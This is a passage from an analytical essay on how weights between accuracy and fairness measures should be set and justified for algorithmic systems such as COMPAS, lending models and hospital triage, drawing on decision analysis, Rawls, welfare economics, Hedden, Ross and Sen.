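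People should therefore discuss the exchange rate and work out the weights afterwards. The question "How important is fairness, from 0 to 1?" has no definite answer until someone fixes the scales. The exchange rate is also easier to picture. Among 10,000 applicants, one point of accuracy is 100 correct predictions, and the bank can ask whether it would accept 100 more mistakes to narrow the gap by three points. If the utilities are curved, the exchange rate changes with the scores, so the bank also has to state the scores it is starting from.

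Putting every measure on a scale from 0 to 1 does not solve the problem. *I think this is fair* (2025), a study of how stakeholders assess fairness, suggests normalising measures this way to make the thresholds people set on them comparable. This makes the numbers easier to read side by side. But the bank's two fairness scales both have 1 as their best score and stay between 0 and 1 for gaps of up to 0.2, yet a point of gap counts five times as much on one as on the other.

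### The range of the options

Analysts commonly give the worst listed option on each measure a score of 0 and the best a score of 100. A measure's weight then has to reflect how much those two options differ on it. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), gives the example of buying a family car. Safety should get a low weight if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, even though most buyers would call it very important, because a high weight would let a negligible difference determine the purchase.

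People don't make this adjustment reliably. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* describes two experiments that compared several ways of asking for weights. When participants stated directly how important each attribute was, their weights did not respond to the range of outcomes, although they should have. A public consultation that asks people to rate the importance of accuracy and fairness is likely to have the same problem.

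Software can hide the issue by rescaling automatically. In *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a model to predict which patients with kidney disease would progress to kidney failure. They measured unfairness by how much lower the model's true positive rate (the share of eventual kidney failures it catches) is for Black, Asian or Hispanic non-white patients than for white patients. The user chooses a weight α for fairness, and accuracy gets 1 − α. Before applying these weights, the method divides any loss of accuracy by how far the ordinary model's accuracy exceeds 50%, and divides unfairness by the ordinary model's unfairness.

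The ordinary model had an accuracy of 0.95 and a mean unfairness of about 0.07. At an α of 0.5, one point of unfairness therefore counts as much as about six points of accuracy (0.45 divided by 0.07). If the ordinary model had started with an accuracy of 0.80 and an unfairness of 0.15, one point of unfairness would have counted as much as two points of accuracy at the same α. A hospital that used the same α on both datasets would have changed the exchange rate between unfairness and accuracy by a factor of about three, probably without noticing.

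In the kidney study, Nakamoto and colleagues tried ten values of α from 0.1 to 0.99 and three ways of combining unfairness across the groups. With one of the three, all ten values selected the same model, so even people who disagreed widely about α would have chosen it. That model cut mean unfairness from 0.07 to 0.01 and lowered accuracy by less than a point. How to combine the groups mattered more. When the method judged models by the worst-treated group, some of the selected models cut the shortfall for Asian patients from 15 points to between 2 and 4, but the share they identified of all patients whose kidneys later failed fell by 6 to 11 points.

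### Kinney's COMPAS figures

Kinney's calculation on the COMPAS data shows how easily people can mistake a scale for a finding. He treated each defendant's score as a probability of re-offending, so that a 7 became 70% and a 10 became 99.99%. He then calculated two measures of accuracy and one of fairness, all of which have a best possible value of 0. His utility function was 1 divided by the distance from 0.

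| Measure | COMPAS's score | Utility | Utility after Kinney's revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −0.459 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| Logarithmic score | −0.740 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Equal opportunity | −0.145 | 6.90 | 1.93 |

Kinney counts people who were predicted to re-offend but did not as false negatives, whereas ProPublica counts them as false positives. His equal opportunity score therefore concerns people who did not re-offend, and he averages their predicted risks instead of applying a cutoff. Within this group, COMPAS gave Black defendants an average risk of nearly 44%, compared with 29% for everyone else. The score is the negative of that gap.

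The weights are positive and add up to one, so COMPAS gets its highest overall value when all the weight is on equal opportunity. This is odd, because COMPAS is best known for failing on that measure. Kinney says we can either accept that COMPAS is "even more inaccurate than it is unfair" or penalize unfairness more harshly by using the natural logarithm of the old utility for equal opportunity. The logarithm lowers COMPAS's utility on that measure to 1.93, so COMPAS then gets its highest overall value from someone who cares only about the Brier score.

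The oddity comes from comparing unlike scales and is not evidence about COMPAS. If we divide the original equal opportunity utility by ten, COMPAS gets 0.69 on it, its lowest score on the three measures. Someone who cares only about equal opportunity would still rank all systems and all lotteries as before. Someone who cares about all three measures could offset the change by multiplying the weight on equal opportunity by ten. So "more inaccurate than unfair" means nothing until someone decides how much inaccuracy is as bad as a given amount of unfairness.

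The odd result also breaks Kinney's rule that the weights must stay fixed in any comparison, because it comes from comparing the values that people with different weights give to a single system. He also suggests varying the weights to find out whom an algorithm will appeal to, but that can work only if the utilities already share a meaningful scale.

His repair lowers the number for equal opportunity, but it also makes unfairness matter less. Narrowing the gap from 0.145 to 0.135 adds 0.51 to the utility under the original function and 0.07 under the revised one. With equal weights, a small improvement in the gap originally added about ten times as much utility as an equal improvement in the Brier score, and after the revision it adds about one and a half times as much. Someone who wanted to punish unfairness more severely would get the opposite. Applying the logarithm to all three measures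 doesn't remove the oddity either, because the utilities are then 0.78, 0.30 and 1.93, and equal opportunity again has the highest.

Comparing COMPAS with another system is more informative. The simplest alternative forecasts 50% for every defendant, which scores −0.5 on the Brier score, −0.693 on the logarithmic score and 0 on equal opportunity. COMPAS does better than this on the Brier score and worse on the other two measures. That result does not depend on any choice of utilities. However, COMPAS scores are deciles, which rank defendants against each other, so the result may partly reflect Kinney's decision to read them as probabilities.

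The comparison also exposes a flaw in both of Kinney's utility functions for equal opportunity. They rise without limit as the gap approaches 0, and he assumes for simplicity that the gap is never exactly 0. With either function, a nearly constant forecast with a small enough gap would beat COMPAS, however small the positive weight a court put on equal opportunity. Kinney warns that a utility with a wide range can outweigh the others and that the weights may have to correct for this, but no positive weight can correct for a utility with no upper limit. A function such as 1 minus the gap would avoid the problem.

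### Counting one concern twice

Two of Kinney's three measures are about accuracy, so weights of one third each give accuracy two thirds of the total. In the bank's case, this kind of imbalance can change which model wins. With equal weights on accuracy and on 1 minus the gap, model B wins, because it leads by 0.12 on fairness and trails by 0.04 on accuracy. If the bank adds three more measures of accuracy, with A leading by 0.04 on each, and gives all five measures equal weight, A's combined lead on accuracy is 0.16 against B's 0.12 on fairness. A then wins, even though nobody at the bank has changed their mind about how much accuracy or fairness matters.

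*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) lets stakeholders divide weight among eight measures of fairness. The measures combine three either/or choices: whether to compare individuals or groups, whether or not to treat existing differences between groups as legitimate, and whether to look at everyone or only at people for whom the favourable outcome is the right one. Each side of each choice appears in four of the eight measures, so equal weights are a compromise on all three disputes, even though they might look like a way of not taking sides. The longer the list of measures, the harder this is to spot.

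Two measures can be correlated and still express different concerns. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* advises against dropping a criterion just because its scores correlate with another's, unless one clearly causes the other. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, argue for measuring both whether a policy treats groups alike and whether the groups end up with similar results. A job training scheme could admit two groups at the same rate, but one might benefit less because it has worse transport or more caring duties. In data from one such programme, they found that one group was nearly 20% less likely to get an internship than another.

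A useful test is whether a difference on the second measure would still matter if two systems tied on the first. For the Brier and logarithmic scores it might matter a little, because the logarithmic score gives confident mistakes a much larger penalty. In that case the bank can first decide how much weight accuracy gets as a whole, then divide that weight between the two scores. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) describes such a hierarchy, in which each measure's final weight is its share within its branch multiplied by the branch's weight.

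### When the value of one measure depends on another

Giving each measure a single weight assumes that the exchange rate between any two measures stays the same whatever the value of a third. Decision analysts call this condition mutual preferential independence, and according to the Government Analysis Function's guide, a weighted sum of separate measures is valid only when it holds. If a stakeholder will not state a preference because "it depends", the condition may not hold.

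Suppose a court is comparing release policies by their accuracy, the gap in false positive rates between two groups, and how long flagged defendants stay in jail. If a judge were asked how much accuracy she would give up to narrow the gap, she might reasonably answer that it depends on the jail time. A gap of ten points does little harm to the worse-treated group if flagged defendants stay a day longer, but a great deal if they stay a year longer.

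The guide recommends trying better measures before using a more complicated formula. Here the court could replace the gap and the length of stay with their product, the average number of extra days that people in one group spend in jail because of mistaken flags. The judge can then say how much accuracy an extra day is worth.

If the court instead keeps both measures and adds a utility function for their combination, as Kinney allows, the weight on the gap no longer measures how much the gap matters, because part of its importance is in the combined term. People would have to discuss exchange rates at several lengths of stay.

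### Compromises that a weighted sum never picks

Suppose three systems have these scores for accuracy and fairness, each on a scale from 0 to 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). The third is on the trade-off frontier, since neither of the others beats it on both measures. Many people would choose it. But if accuracy has a weight of w and fairness has 1 − w, the weighted totals are w, 1 − w and 0.45. One of the first two is always at least 0.5, so the third system never has the highest total.

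On a chart of the two scores, all the points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the sum means moving the line outwards, at the same slope, until it touches the last available system. If the frontier bulges outwards, each system on it can be reached with some choice of weights. But the compromise lies in a dent in the frontier, so no choice of weights will select it.

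Kinney's formula can avoid this because it adds up utilities, which can be curved functions of the scores. Suppose the first improvements on each measure matter most, so that the utility of a score is its square root. The extreme systems keep their utilities of 1 and 0, while the compromise gets 0.67 on each measure. The compromise now has the highest weighted sum for any w between about 0.33 and 0.67. Diminishing returns like these are common. In the Government Analysis Function's example of a crisis call service, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value, while going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10.

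The curve has to bend the right way, though, and the ones Kinney uses for illustration bend the other way. Suppose one system falls short of the best score by 0.1 on the first measure and 0.9 on the second, another does the reverse, and a third falls short by 0.4 on both. With equal weights on the raw scores, the third system wins. With Kinney's original function on both measures, the totals before weighting are 11.1 for each extreme system and 5.0 for the compromise, which now loses at every possible weight. The shape of a utility function is therefore also a value judgement, about whether moderate results on every measure can make up for not being excellent on any.

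Designers often weight raw scores without using the curves. Wei and Niethammer (2020), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, point out that almost all methods for building fairness into a model during training minimise error plus a constant times unfairness, which is a weighted sum of raw scores. A designer who tries many values of the constant may never find the models that lie in a dent in the Pareto front, and a committee shown only the resulting models will not know that the others were possible.

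Wei and Niethammer instead take a model's shortfall from the best achievable score on each measure, multiply each shortfall by a weight, and minimise the larger of the two results. In the first example, with equal weights, the larger result is 0.5 for each extreme system and 0.275 for the compromise, so the compromise is the best choice by this method. The method can reach every system on the frontier and takes no more computing than the usual one. It would conflict with the argument for a weighted sum if it were used to make the final judgement, but Wei and Niethammer use it to produce a range of models from which someone else, such as a regulator, can choose.

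Champion notes in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning* that equal steps in the weights need not produce equal steps in the results, even where the weights can reach every compromise. An experiment by Rahman and colleagues on the COMPAS data illustrates this. They divided the fairness weight between a measure that compares similar individuals and one that compares whole groups. On both measures, 1 means parity.

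| Weight on individuals | Weight on groups | Score for individuals | Score for groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The individual measure loses six points with the first shift of 0.4 in the weights and two with the second. A negotiator who settled for 0.5 as the midpoint would have given up three quarters of the eight points.

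Raising a measure's weight can lower its score. In a few of Rahman and colleagues' tests, when the weight on group fairness was already close to 1, raising it further made both fairness measures worse. They leave the cause to future work, but one possibility is that the two measures were also competing with accuracy. Suppose model X scores 0.90 on group fairness and 0.50 on individual fairness, model Y scores 0.85 and 0.30, and Y's better accuracy adds 0.10 to its total. If the fairness weight is split equally between the two measures, X gains 0.125 more than Y from fairness, so X wins. If all of that weight goes to group fairness, X gains only 0.05 more, so Y wins even though it scores lower on group fairness.

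## Can the weights be derived from a theory of justice or welfare?

A bank that has agreed on its scales still has to decide how many correct predictions it would give up to narrow a gap between groups. If a moral theory required a particular balance, the bank could work out its weights without asking anyone. Kinney thinks the weights "are likely not going to be derivable from first principles", that is, from general axioms without consulting the people concerned. But he gives the point only a couple of sentences, and several philosophers and computer scientists have made serious attempts to derive such weights.

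### Putting the worst-off first

In *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, Buijsman (2023) starts from John Rawls's theory of justice, which ranks its principles in a strict order. The first is equal basic liberties. The second is fair equality of opportunity, which means that people's social background does not affect their chances of getting a position. The third is the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they most benefit the least advantaged.

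Buijsman turns the last two principles into instructions for designers. If a system controls access to positions in society, as in hiring or education, the designer should usually aim for demographic parity and accept some loss of accuracy. Otherwise, the designer should pick the system that leaves the worst-off with the highest welfare, even if another system would produce a smaller gap between groups.

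Under this approach, a designer protects the worst-off group and gives up accuracy for as long as that group gains from it. The designer also watches the measure of the error that hurts the group most. In lending, that error is a loan to someone who cannot repay it. In diagnosing lung cancer, Buijsman expects a missed case to do more harm than a false alarm, as long as doctors run further tests before treating anyone.

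He applies the idea to a study of mortgage applications, which compared an ordinary model with one that its designers had adjusted for fairness.

| | Ordinary model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in approval rates | 17.4 points | 1.46 points |
| Loans to black applicants | 4,722 | 12,494 |
| Average loan to a black applicant | $258,280 | $163,820 |

The adjusted model nearly achieves demographic parity and raises total lending to black applicants from about $1.2 billion to about $2.0 billion. But it also raises the overall false positive rate, the share of people unable to repay who get a loan anyway, by 362%. Buijsman suspects that many of the black borrowers, possibly more than half, would end up in debt they could not repay, although the study does not report the figure. If that harm outweighs the benefit of the extra good loans, the difference principle favours the ordinary model,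 despite its bias.

The reasoning does produce weights. For the worst-off group,

Welfare = (b × R × TPR) − (h × D × FPR)

where R is the number of applicants who would repay and D the number who would default, b is the benefit of a loan that the borrower repays, and h is the harm of a default. TPR and FPR are the shares of R and D who get loans. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants would repay, and a default does three times as much harm as a repaid loan does good. An extra point of TPR means six more good loans, worth 6 units of benefit. An extra point of FPR means four more defaults, which cost 12. So a point of FPR should count twice as much as a point of TPR.

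The answer depends on the ratio of h to b. If a default does only as much harm as a repaid loan does good, a point of FPR counts two thirds as much as a point of TPR. Buijsman accepts that no measure of welfare suits every decision and that choosing one involves value judgements. He suggests starting with the goods the system hands out, such as loans. But the bank cannot work out from a count of loans how many repaid loans make up for one default.

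Someone also has to decide who the worst-off are. In healthcare they could be the sickest people or the poorest. Buijsman sees merit in both answers but chooses the poorest, because Rawls was concerned with people's position in society as a whole. Buijsman adds that healthcare might fall under equality of opportunity, in which case the hospital would aim for equal rates instead. Rawls also had difficulty defining the worst-off in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He suggested counting everyone with no more than an unskilled worker's income and wealth, or everyone below half the median, and admitted that any such cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

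Giving strict priority to the worst-off is itself a strong judgement about importance. If a model gains each person in the poorest group a dollar and costs each person in the next poorest group a thousand, the difference principle favours it. Rawls thought such cases would rarely arise in the basic institutions of a society, where the fortunes of different classes tend to move together, but they could easily arise for one bank's lending model. Buijsman responds to worries about scale by saying that companies are part of society and should follow its principles too, but this doesn't show that the principle gives sensible results in a case like this one. He also says that other theories of justice would lead to other trade-offs, so a designer needs a reason to prefer Rawls's.

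### Valuing outcomes instead of measures

A designer can also try to derive weights without Rawls, from how errors affect people. A false positive matters because it can put someone in jail or in debt. If the designer puts a value on those outcomes, the importance of each kind of error follows from how often it leads to them, and the fairness measures need no weights of their own.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a hospital programme that gives extra care to patients with complex needs. It has room for about 1,000 of roughly 50,000 patients. The hospital could enrol the patients most likely to have high medical costs, or it could also require the false negative rate, the share of high-cost patients it misses, to be the same for Black and white patients.

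| | High-cost patients enrolled | Black patients enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness condition | 758 | 205 |
| Equal false negative rates | 747 | 113 |

As in the college example, the condition makes the hospital worse at helping both sick patients and Black patients. Black patients in these data are more likely to have high costs, so the unconstrained rule misses a smaller share of those who do, and equalising the rates means setting a higher threshold for Black patients. A hospital with both aims would do better to value them directly.

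The hospital still has to decide what counts as helping patients. Among patients with the same expected costs, Black patients are more likely to have five or more chronic conditions, probably because they have had worse access to care. The hospital would therefore enrol different people if it ranked patients by illness instead of cost. Ranking them by how much the programme would improve their health would change the list again, because Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimate a correlation of only 0.05 between that improvement and a patient's number of chronic conditions. After choosing its outcomes, the hospital also has to choose a point on the frontier between them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call that choice difficult and offer no formula for it.

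### Whose costs count?

*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) extends the welfare approach by giving separate utilities to the decision-maker and to the people it decides about. Separating them can change who gets a loan. Suppose the lender gains 1 if the borrower repays and loses 4 if she defaults, while the borrower gains 3 if she repays and loses 2 if she defaults. A refusal is worth 0 to both. On average, the lender gains from the loan only if the chance of repayment is above 80%, while the borrower gains if it is above 40%. If their utilities count equally, the cutoff is 60%.

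Once the numbers are set, the arithmetic is indisputable, but it does not determine how much the borrower's utility should count against the lender's. It also assumes that a unit of utility means the same for both. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) defends such comparisons between people when a government makes them for the sake of fair distribution. A private bank has a weaker claim to make them on its customers' behalf.

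Gupta and colleagues add an imaginary social planner, who judges how borrowers' utilities differ between groups. A Rawlsian planner wants to maximize the worse-off group's average utility, while an egalitarian planner wants to minimize the gap between groups. In a dataset of German loans, with separate lending rules for each group, policies that did well by the Rawlsian standard could keep about 98% of the lender's maximum utility. Closing the gap entirely reduced the lender's utility by more than a quarter of that maximum. The data and the borrowers' utilities were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the choice of planner.

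Sometimes a lottery among borderline applicants narrows the gap at less cost to the lender than any fixed cutoff. Gupta and colleagues let the people involved decide whether it is morally acceptable for a bank to allocate loans by lottery, and which policy to choose. They also acknowledge that people may contest the utilities. They aim to show stakeholders the available trade-offs before anyone commits to one.

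### How much inequality is too much?

Between adding up everyone's benefits and caring only about the worst-off lies a continuous range of views. A formula associated with the economist Anthony Atkinson covers all of them:

Welfare = Σ uᵢ^(1−ε) ÷ (1−ε)

Here uᵢ is the benefit to group i, and ε measures aversion to inequality. Suppose one system gives two equally large groups average benefits of 100 and 40, while another gives them 80 and 50. If ε is 0, only the total matters, and the first system ranks higher, with 140 against 130. If ε is 1, the formula becomes the sum of the logarithms of the benefits, and the two systems tie. Above 1, the second ranks higher. As ε grows without limit, the ranking approaches Rawls's.

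This family of formulas follows from a few axioms, such as that it should not matter which group holds which position. But the axioms don't determine ε, which a bank needs to know to choose between these two systems.

*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) bases a welfare measure of this kind on a thought experiment in which a person judges a system without knowing which of the affected people she will be. The experiment encourages impartiality but does not fix ε either. Harsanyi used it to argue for maximising average utility, and Rawls to argue for protecting the worst-off. They disagreed about how cautious a person should be in that position.

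In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) state openly where their weight comes from. They consider a public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, that could offer clients rides to court, since a client who misses a hearing risks arrest. Spending each dollar where it most improves attendance favours clients who live near the courthouse, and the county's Vietnamese residents tend to live further away. In a simulation with a budget of about $80,000, this policy spends an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. They therefore define the office's utility as the value of the rides and court appearances, minus a constant weight, λ, times the differences in spending between groups.

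No theory determines the weight λ. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest showing policymakers pairs of outcomes and finding the λ that best fits their choices. They also asked 136 Americans to divide rides to court between Black and white clients in an imaginary county where Black residents live further from court. Most were willing to accept somewhat fewer court appearances to give Black clients more rides. Democrats and Republicans both gave Black clients about half the rides on average, but answers varied widely within each party.

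A designer cannot avoid these judgements by imposing a fairness condition and ignoring welfare. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) proves that a lender who maximises profit under a limit on the gap in lending rates behaves exactly like one who trades profit against a certain measure of welfare. That measure gives positive weights to loans to the disadvantaged group and negative weights to loans to the advantaged group, and few people would choose negative weights deliberately. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, think that attention to outcomes gives a strong basis for criticising fairness measures, but concede that it may not offer a workable way to choose, because of uncertainty, subjectivity and the problem of adding up different people's interests.

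### Do most fairness measures deserve any weight?

Setting the weights would be much easier if most fairness measures did not actually measure fairness. Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that, of eleven popular criteria, only calibration could be a requirement of fairness. In his example, each person gets a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random to room A or room B. An algorithm reads the label, reports that chance as the person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

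In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and eight have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, ten have coins labelled 0.6 and ten have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land in exactly these proportions, half the people in each room get heads, and the algorithm's results are as follows.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of predicted heads that land heads | 75% | 60% |
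| Share of people predicted heads | 60% | 50% |

The algorithm violates every criterion except calibration, even though the base rates are equal. Yet it ignores the rooms, uses the only relevant fact, and predicts as well as anyone could. Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair, so the other criteria are not necessary for fairness, and violating them does not count against the algorithm even slightly. If that holds in general, anyone who values those criteria only as requirements of fairness should give them zero weight.

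Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply that she published with three colleagues, in which they object that a coin's label describes that coin, whereas a system like COMPAS judges one person by what other people did. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, thinks the example can be revised to meet this objection. In the revised example, a factory makes coins in batches, all the coins in a batch have the same bias, and the labels are based on how earlier coins in the batch landed. The algorithm now judges each coin by how others behaved, and it still treats nobody unfairly.

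Fleisher seems right about that, but this example alone doesn't justify setting the weights to zero. A gap in error rates may be harmless between two randomly filled rooms and still matter between racial groups with a history of unequal treatment. Hedden acknowledges this difference between race and room membership, and rightly says that a single counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary. But to show that a measure deserves no weight in a Florida court, he would need an argument about cases of that kind.

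Hedden also limits his claim to predictions. He accepts that decisions based on a fair prediction can have unjust effects, and suggests that other changes may remedy them, such as different risk thresholds for different groups or criminal justice reform. Kinney's weights, however, measure the overall value of using a system. A court can care that black defendants who would not re-offend spend longer in jail than their white counterparts, even if it does not blame the algorithm.

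Calibration has critics too. In one of Fleisher's examples, a city wants to remove lead paint from houses, and because a missed house could poison a child, it gives every house the highest risk score. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so the same score means a different risk for each group, yet nobody has grounds for complaint. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, points out that each person belongs to many groups. A score could be calibrated for race and for sex and still understate the risk for Black women, so somebody has to choose the groups for which calibration matters. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that calibration also permits discrimination. A bank that wanted to turn away creditworthy Black applicants from poor areas could score applicants by postcode alone, ignoring everything else it knows about them. Its scores would be calibrated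 as long as Black and white applicants in the same postcode defaulted equally often.

Fleisher's own view is that all these criteria are evidence. A gap in false positive rates gives people a reason to suspect unfairness, and the strength of that reason depends on what else they know. If Fleisher is right, such a gap may not belong in a weighted sum. It would be like a fever, which a doctor uses as a sign of infection without deciding how much each degree matters. But a court that found the cause of a gap would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up to remove it.

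Even someone who accepts Hedden's whole argument still faces trade-offs. Hedden describes a case in which the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 30% chance. The only way to make calibrated predictions is to judge people by their room, and many people think fairness forbids judging people by their group. Hedden says he is inclined to keep calibration and give up blindness to groups, which is a judgement about the relative importance of the two.

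### Weighting theories by confidence

Someone who cannot decide between moral theories might weight each by her confidence that it is true. Michele Loi and Markus Christen proposed this in 2021 for insurance companies. As Buijsman describes their method, it scores each algorithm on six moral principles. Three concern kinds of discrimination, and the others are utilitarianism, egalitarianism and prioritarianism (which gives extra importance to benefits for the worse off). On the principle about gender discrimination, for example, the algorithm that discriminates most might score −100, a better one −50 and an ideal one 0. The user multiplies each score by the probability that the principle is true, then adds up the results for each algorithm.

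This approach is attractive because it lets people act sensibly without first settling which moral theory is right. Buijsman objects that nobody has clear rules for setting the scores or the probabilities, and that choosing between abstract theories may be harder than choosing between false positives and false negatives in a particular case.

The more serious problem is how to set the scores. Suppose an insurer is 60% confident in egalitarianism and 40% confident in utilitarianism. Algorithm X is more accurate and algorithm Y is more equal, so X scores 0 under utilitarianism and −100 under egalitarianism, and Y scores the reverse. Weighted by the insurer's confidence, X scores −60 and Y scores −40, so Y wins. But suppose the inequality under X is slight, and the insurer decides that X's egalitarian score should be only −10. X's weighted score is now −6 and X wins, although the insurer's confidence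 in each theory has not changed. To set the scores, the insurer has to judge how a small loss of equality compares with a large loss of welfare, which is the judgement the method was supposed to replace.

Confidence is also different from importance. A person may be certain that welfare and equality both matter but have no idea how to balance them. The method can't help her, because it requires doubt about which theory is right, and she has no such doubt.

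### Rawls and the priority problem

Rawls described this predicament in *A Theory of Justice* and named it the priority problem. He called a view intuitionist if it has several basic principles that can conflict and no rule for weighing them, so that people have to strike whatever balance seems right to them. Two people may both believe in equality and in total welfare, weight them differently, and disagree about almost every policy. Rawls therefore considered the weights essential to any account of justice, and called an account without them "but half a conception".

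Rawls saw two ways to reduce the reliance on intuition. One is to adopt a single principle, as utilitarians do, which leaves nothing to weigh. The other, which he preferred, is to rank the principles in strict order, so that a later one matters only once the earlier ones are satisfied. He conceded that a strict order cannot be exactly right in general, though it may be a good approximation in some conditions. It is a poor approximation for accuracy and fairness measures, because it can sacrifice a great deal of accuracy for almost no gain in fairness.

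Rawls accepted that intuitionism might be true, because nothing guarantees that all our judgements about justice follow from principles. He thought the only way to refute it was to produce principles that explain the weights we think appropriate. Buijsman and the welfare theorists come closest to doing this, because their principles can be used to calculate exact weights from facts about people's lives, but only after someone has supplied the value of h, ε or λ.

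### Ross and Sen on judgement

The British philosopher W. D. Ross was the kind of intuitionist Rawls had in mind. In *The Right and the Good* (1930) he listed several basic duties, such as keeping promises, repairing harm one has done, and helping others. Each duty counts in favour of an act, but another duty can outweigh it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend should break the promise if she comes across an accident and can help the victims. Ross thought there was no general rule for how strong each duty is compared with the others, and that people have to judge each case.

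Ross did think judgement had limits. Suppose keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else. He was sure that one extra unit would not justify breaking the promise, and equally sure that a large enough difference would. So we can know that the exchange rate lies between two extremes without being able to calculate it. If Ross is right that the strength of a duty depends on the case, a court should also be wary of reusing its weights, because the right exchange rate for release before trial may be wrong for sentencing.

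The economist Amartya Sen faced a similar problem in measuring how well people's lives go. He proposed measuring their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as eating well or taking part in community life. Capabilities have no common unit, so any overall assessment needs weights. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen argued that setting these weights requires public discussion and should not be left to experts with a formula. In a 2004 essay, *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, he accepted lists of important capabilities but objected to theorists fixing one list for every purpose. He argued that what belongs on a list, and how much it counts, depends on the list's use and on social conditions, and that people come to understand the value of a capability better by discussing it.

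Sen argued that people can compare some options without agreeing on exact weights. Agreement on a range is often enough to produce a partial ranking that they can act on. He favored discussion partly because it brings out considerations that a theorist would miss, and partly because of a concern about who is entitled to decide, which even a perfect theory of justice would not remove.

### Kinney's argument from abstraction

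Kinney himself argues briefly that expecting to derive the weights would ignore the warnings of Andrew Selbst and colleagues about using formal methods to solve contextual problems. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), their paper, describes five traps for designers who study an algorithm apart from its surroundings. One is to assume that mathematics can capture the whole meaning of fairness. People contest that meaning, and it depends on procedures and context, so no mathematical argument can choose between conflicting definitions. Another is to assume that a tool built for one setting will work in a different one.

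These warnings count against deriving the weights from a theorem. They count less against Buijsman, whose argument is moral and depends heavily on context. He uses the same principle to recommend watching false positives in lending and false negatives in medicine. Weights that vary with the context can still follow from a theory if the theory takes facts about the context as inputs. Kinney is therefore right to write "likely", because he gives a reason to expect derivations to fail but does not prove that they must.

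### What the arguments support

People who say that theory cannot settle the weights may mean any of these things:

- No theory fixes the weights.
- Theory narrows the weights to a range.
- The right weights exist, but nobody can know them from theory alone.

The arguments support only the claim that no known theory fixes the weights without contestable judgements about harm. Saying that no theory fixes them at all would be too strong, because a utilitarian who knew how every decision would affect everyone's welfare could calculate exact weights, and so could a Rawlsian who had settled who the worst-off are and how to measure their welfare. But in practice both have to make contestable judgements about harm before they can begin, and neither can give everyone else a decisive reason to accept the theory. A future theory might avoid such judgements, although so far each attempt has moved the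 judgement elsewhere without removing it.

The claim that theory can narrow the choice to a range has the best support. In the loan example, if both parties' utilities count, the cutoff must lie between 40% and 80%, however much weight each gets. A lender who used 90% would make both sides worse off. In the hospital example, someone who cares only about enrolling high-cost patients and Black patients has no reason to insist on equal false negative rates. Theory can rule out a lot this way, but the remaining range may be wide. A large share of a bank's applicants could have a chance of repayment between 40% and 80%, and the range would move if people disputed the utilities.

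Ross believed that each case has a right answer, which people have to find by judgement. The arguments here are compatible with that but do not establish it. Thoughtful people will disagree about the weights, as the Americans dividing up rides to court did, whether the right weights are hard to see or do not exist. Sen's case for public discussion holds either way, because a county that has to allocate the rides still needs a λ.

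## In what sense do the weights express someone's values?

If theory alone does not fix the weights, whoever sets them has to draw on a view of what matters. Kinney writes that the weights and utility functions "encode an agent's values". He treats scores as findings. Anyone can check COMPAS's −0.145 for equal opportunity by running his code on the same data, and the number is the same whether or not the gap bothers them.

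This separation should help people argue productively. If two members of a court's committee disagree about COMPAS, they can check whether they are using different scores. If they are, at least one of them has made a mistake. If they agree on the scores but have different weights or utility functions, they seem to want different things.

### Choices inside a score

Scores also depend partly on values, because someone has to make several choices before calculating one. Every accuracy measure needs a ground truth, meaning a record of what happened. For COMPAS, that record shows whether police arrested the defendant again within two years. A fairness measure usually also needs groups to compare. Kinney compared Black defendants with everyone else, whereas ProPublica compared them with white defendants.

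An accuracy measure also needs a rule for how much each case counts towards the average. Kinney counts all defendants equally, and notes that this suits someone who cares equally about accurate predictions in every case. A hospital might care more about accuracy in severe cases. Suppose one diagnostic tool is right for 95% of 900 mild cases and 60% of 100 severe ones, while another is right for 85% of both. If every case counts equally, the first tool is more accurate, with 91.5% against 85%. If each severe case counts nine times as much as a mild one, the first tool's accuracy falls to 77.5%, below the second's 85%. In choosing a rule, the hospital would judge how much each kind of case matters before it set any weight on accuracy.

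### Weights that nobody chose

A team that always picks the most accurate model gives fairness a weight of zero, even if nobody on the team has ever discussed weights. With any positive weight, a gain in fairness would justify a small enough loss of accuracy.

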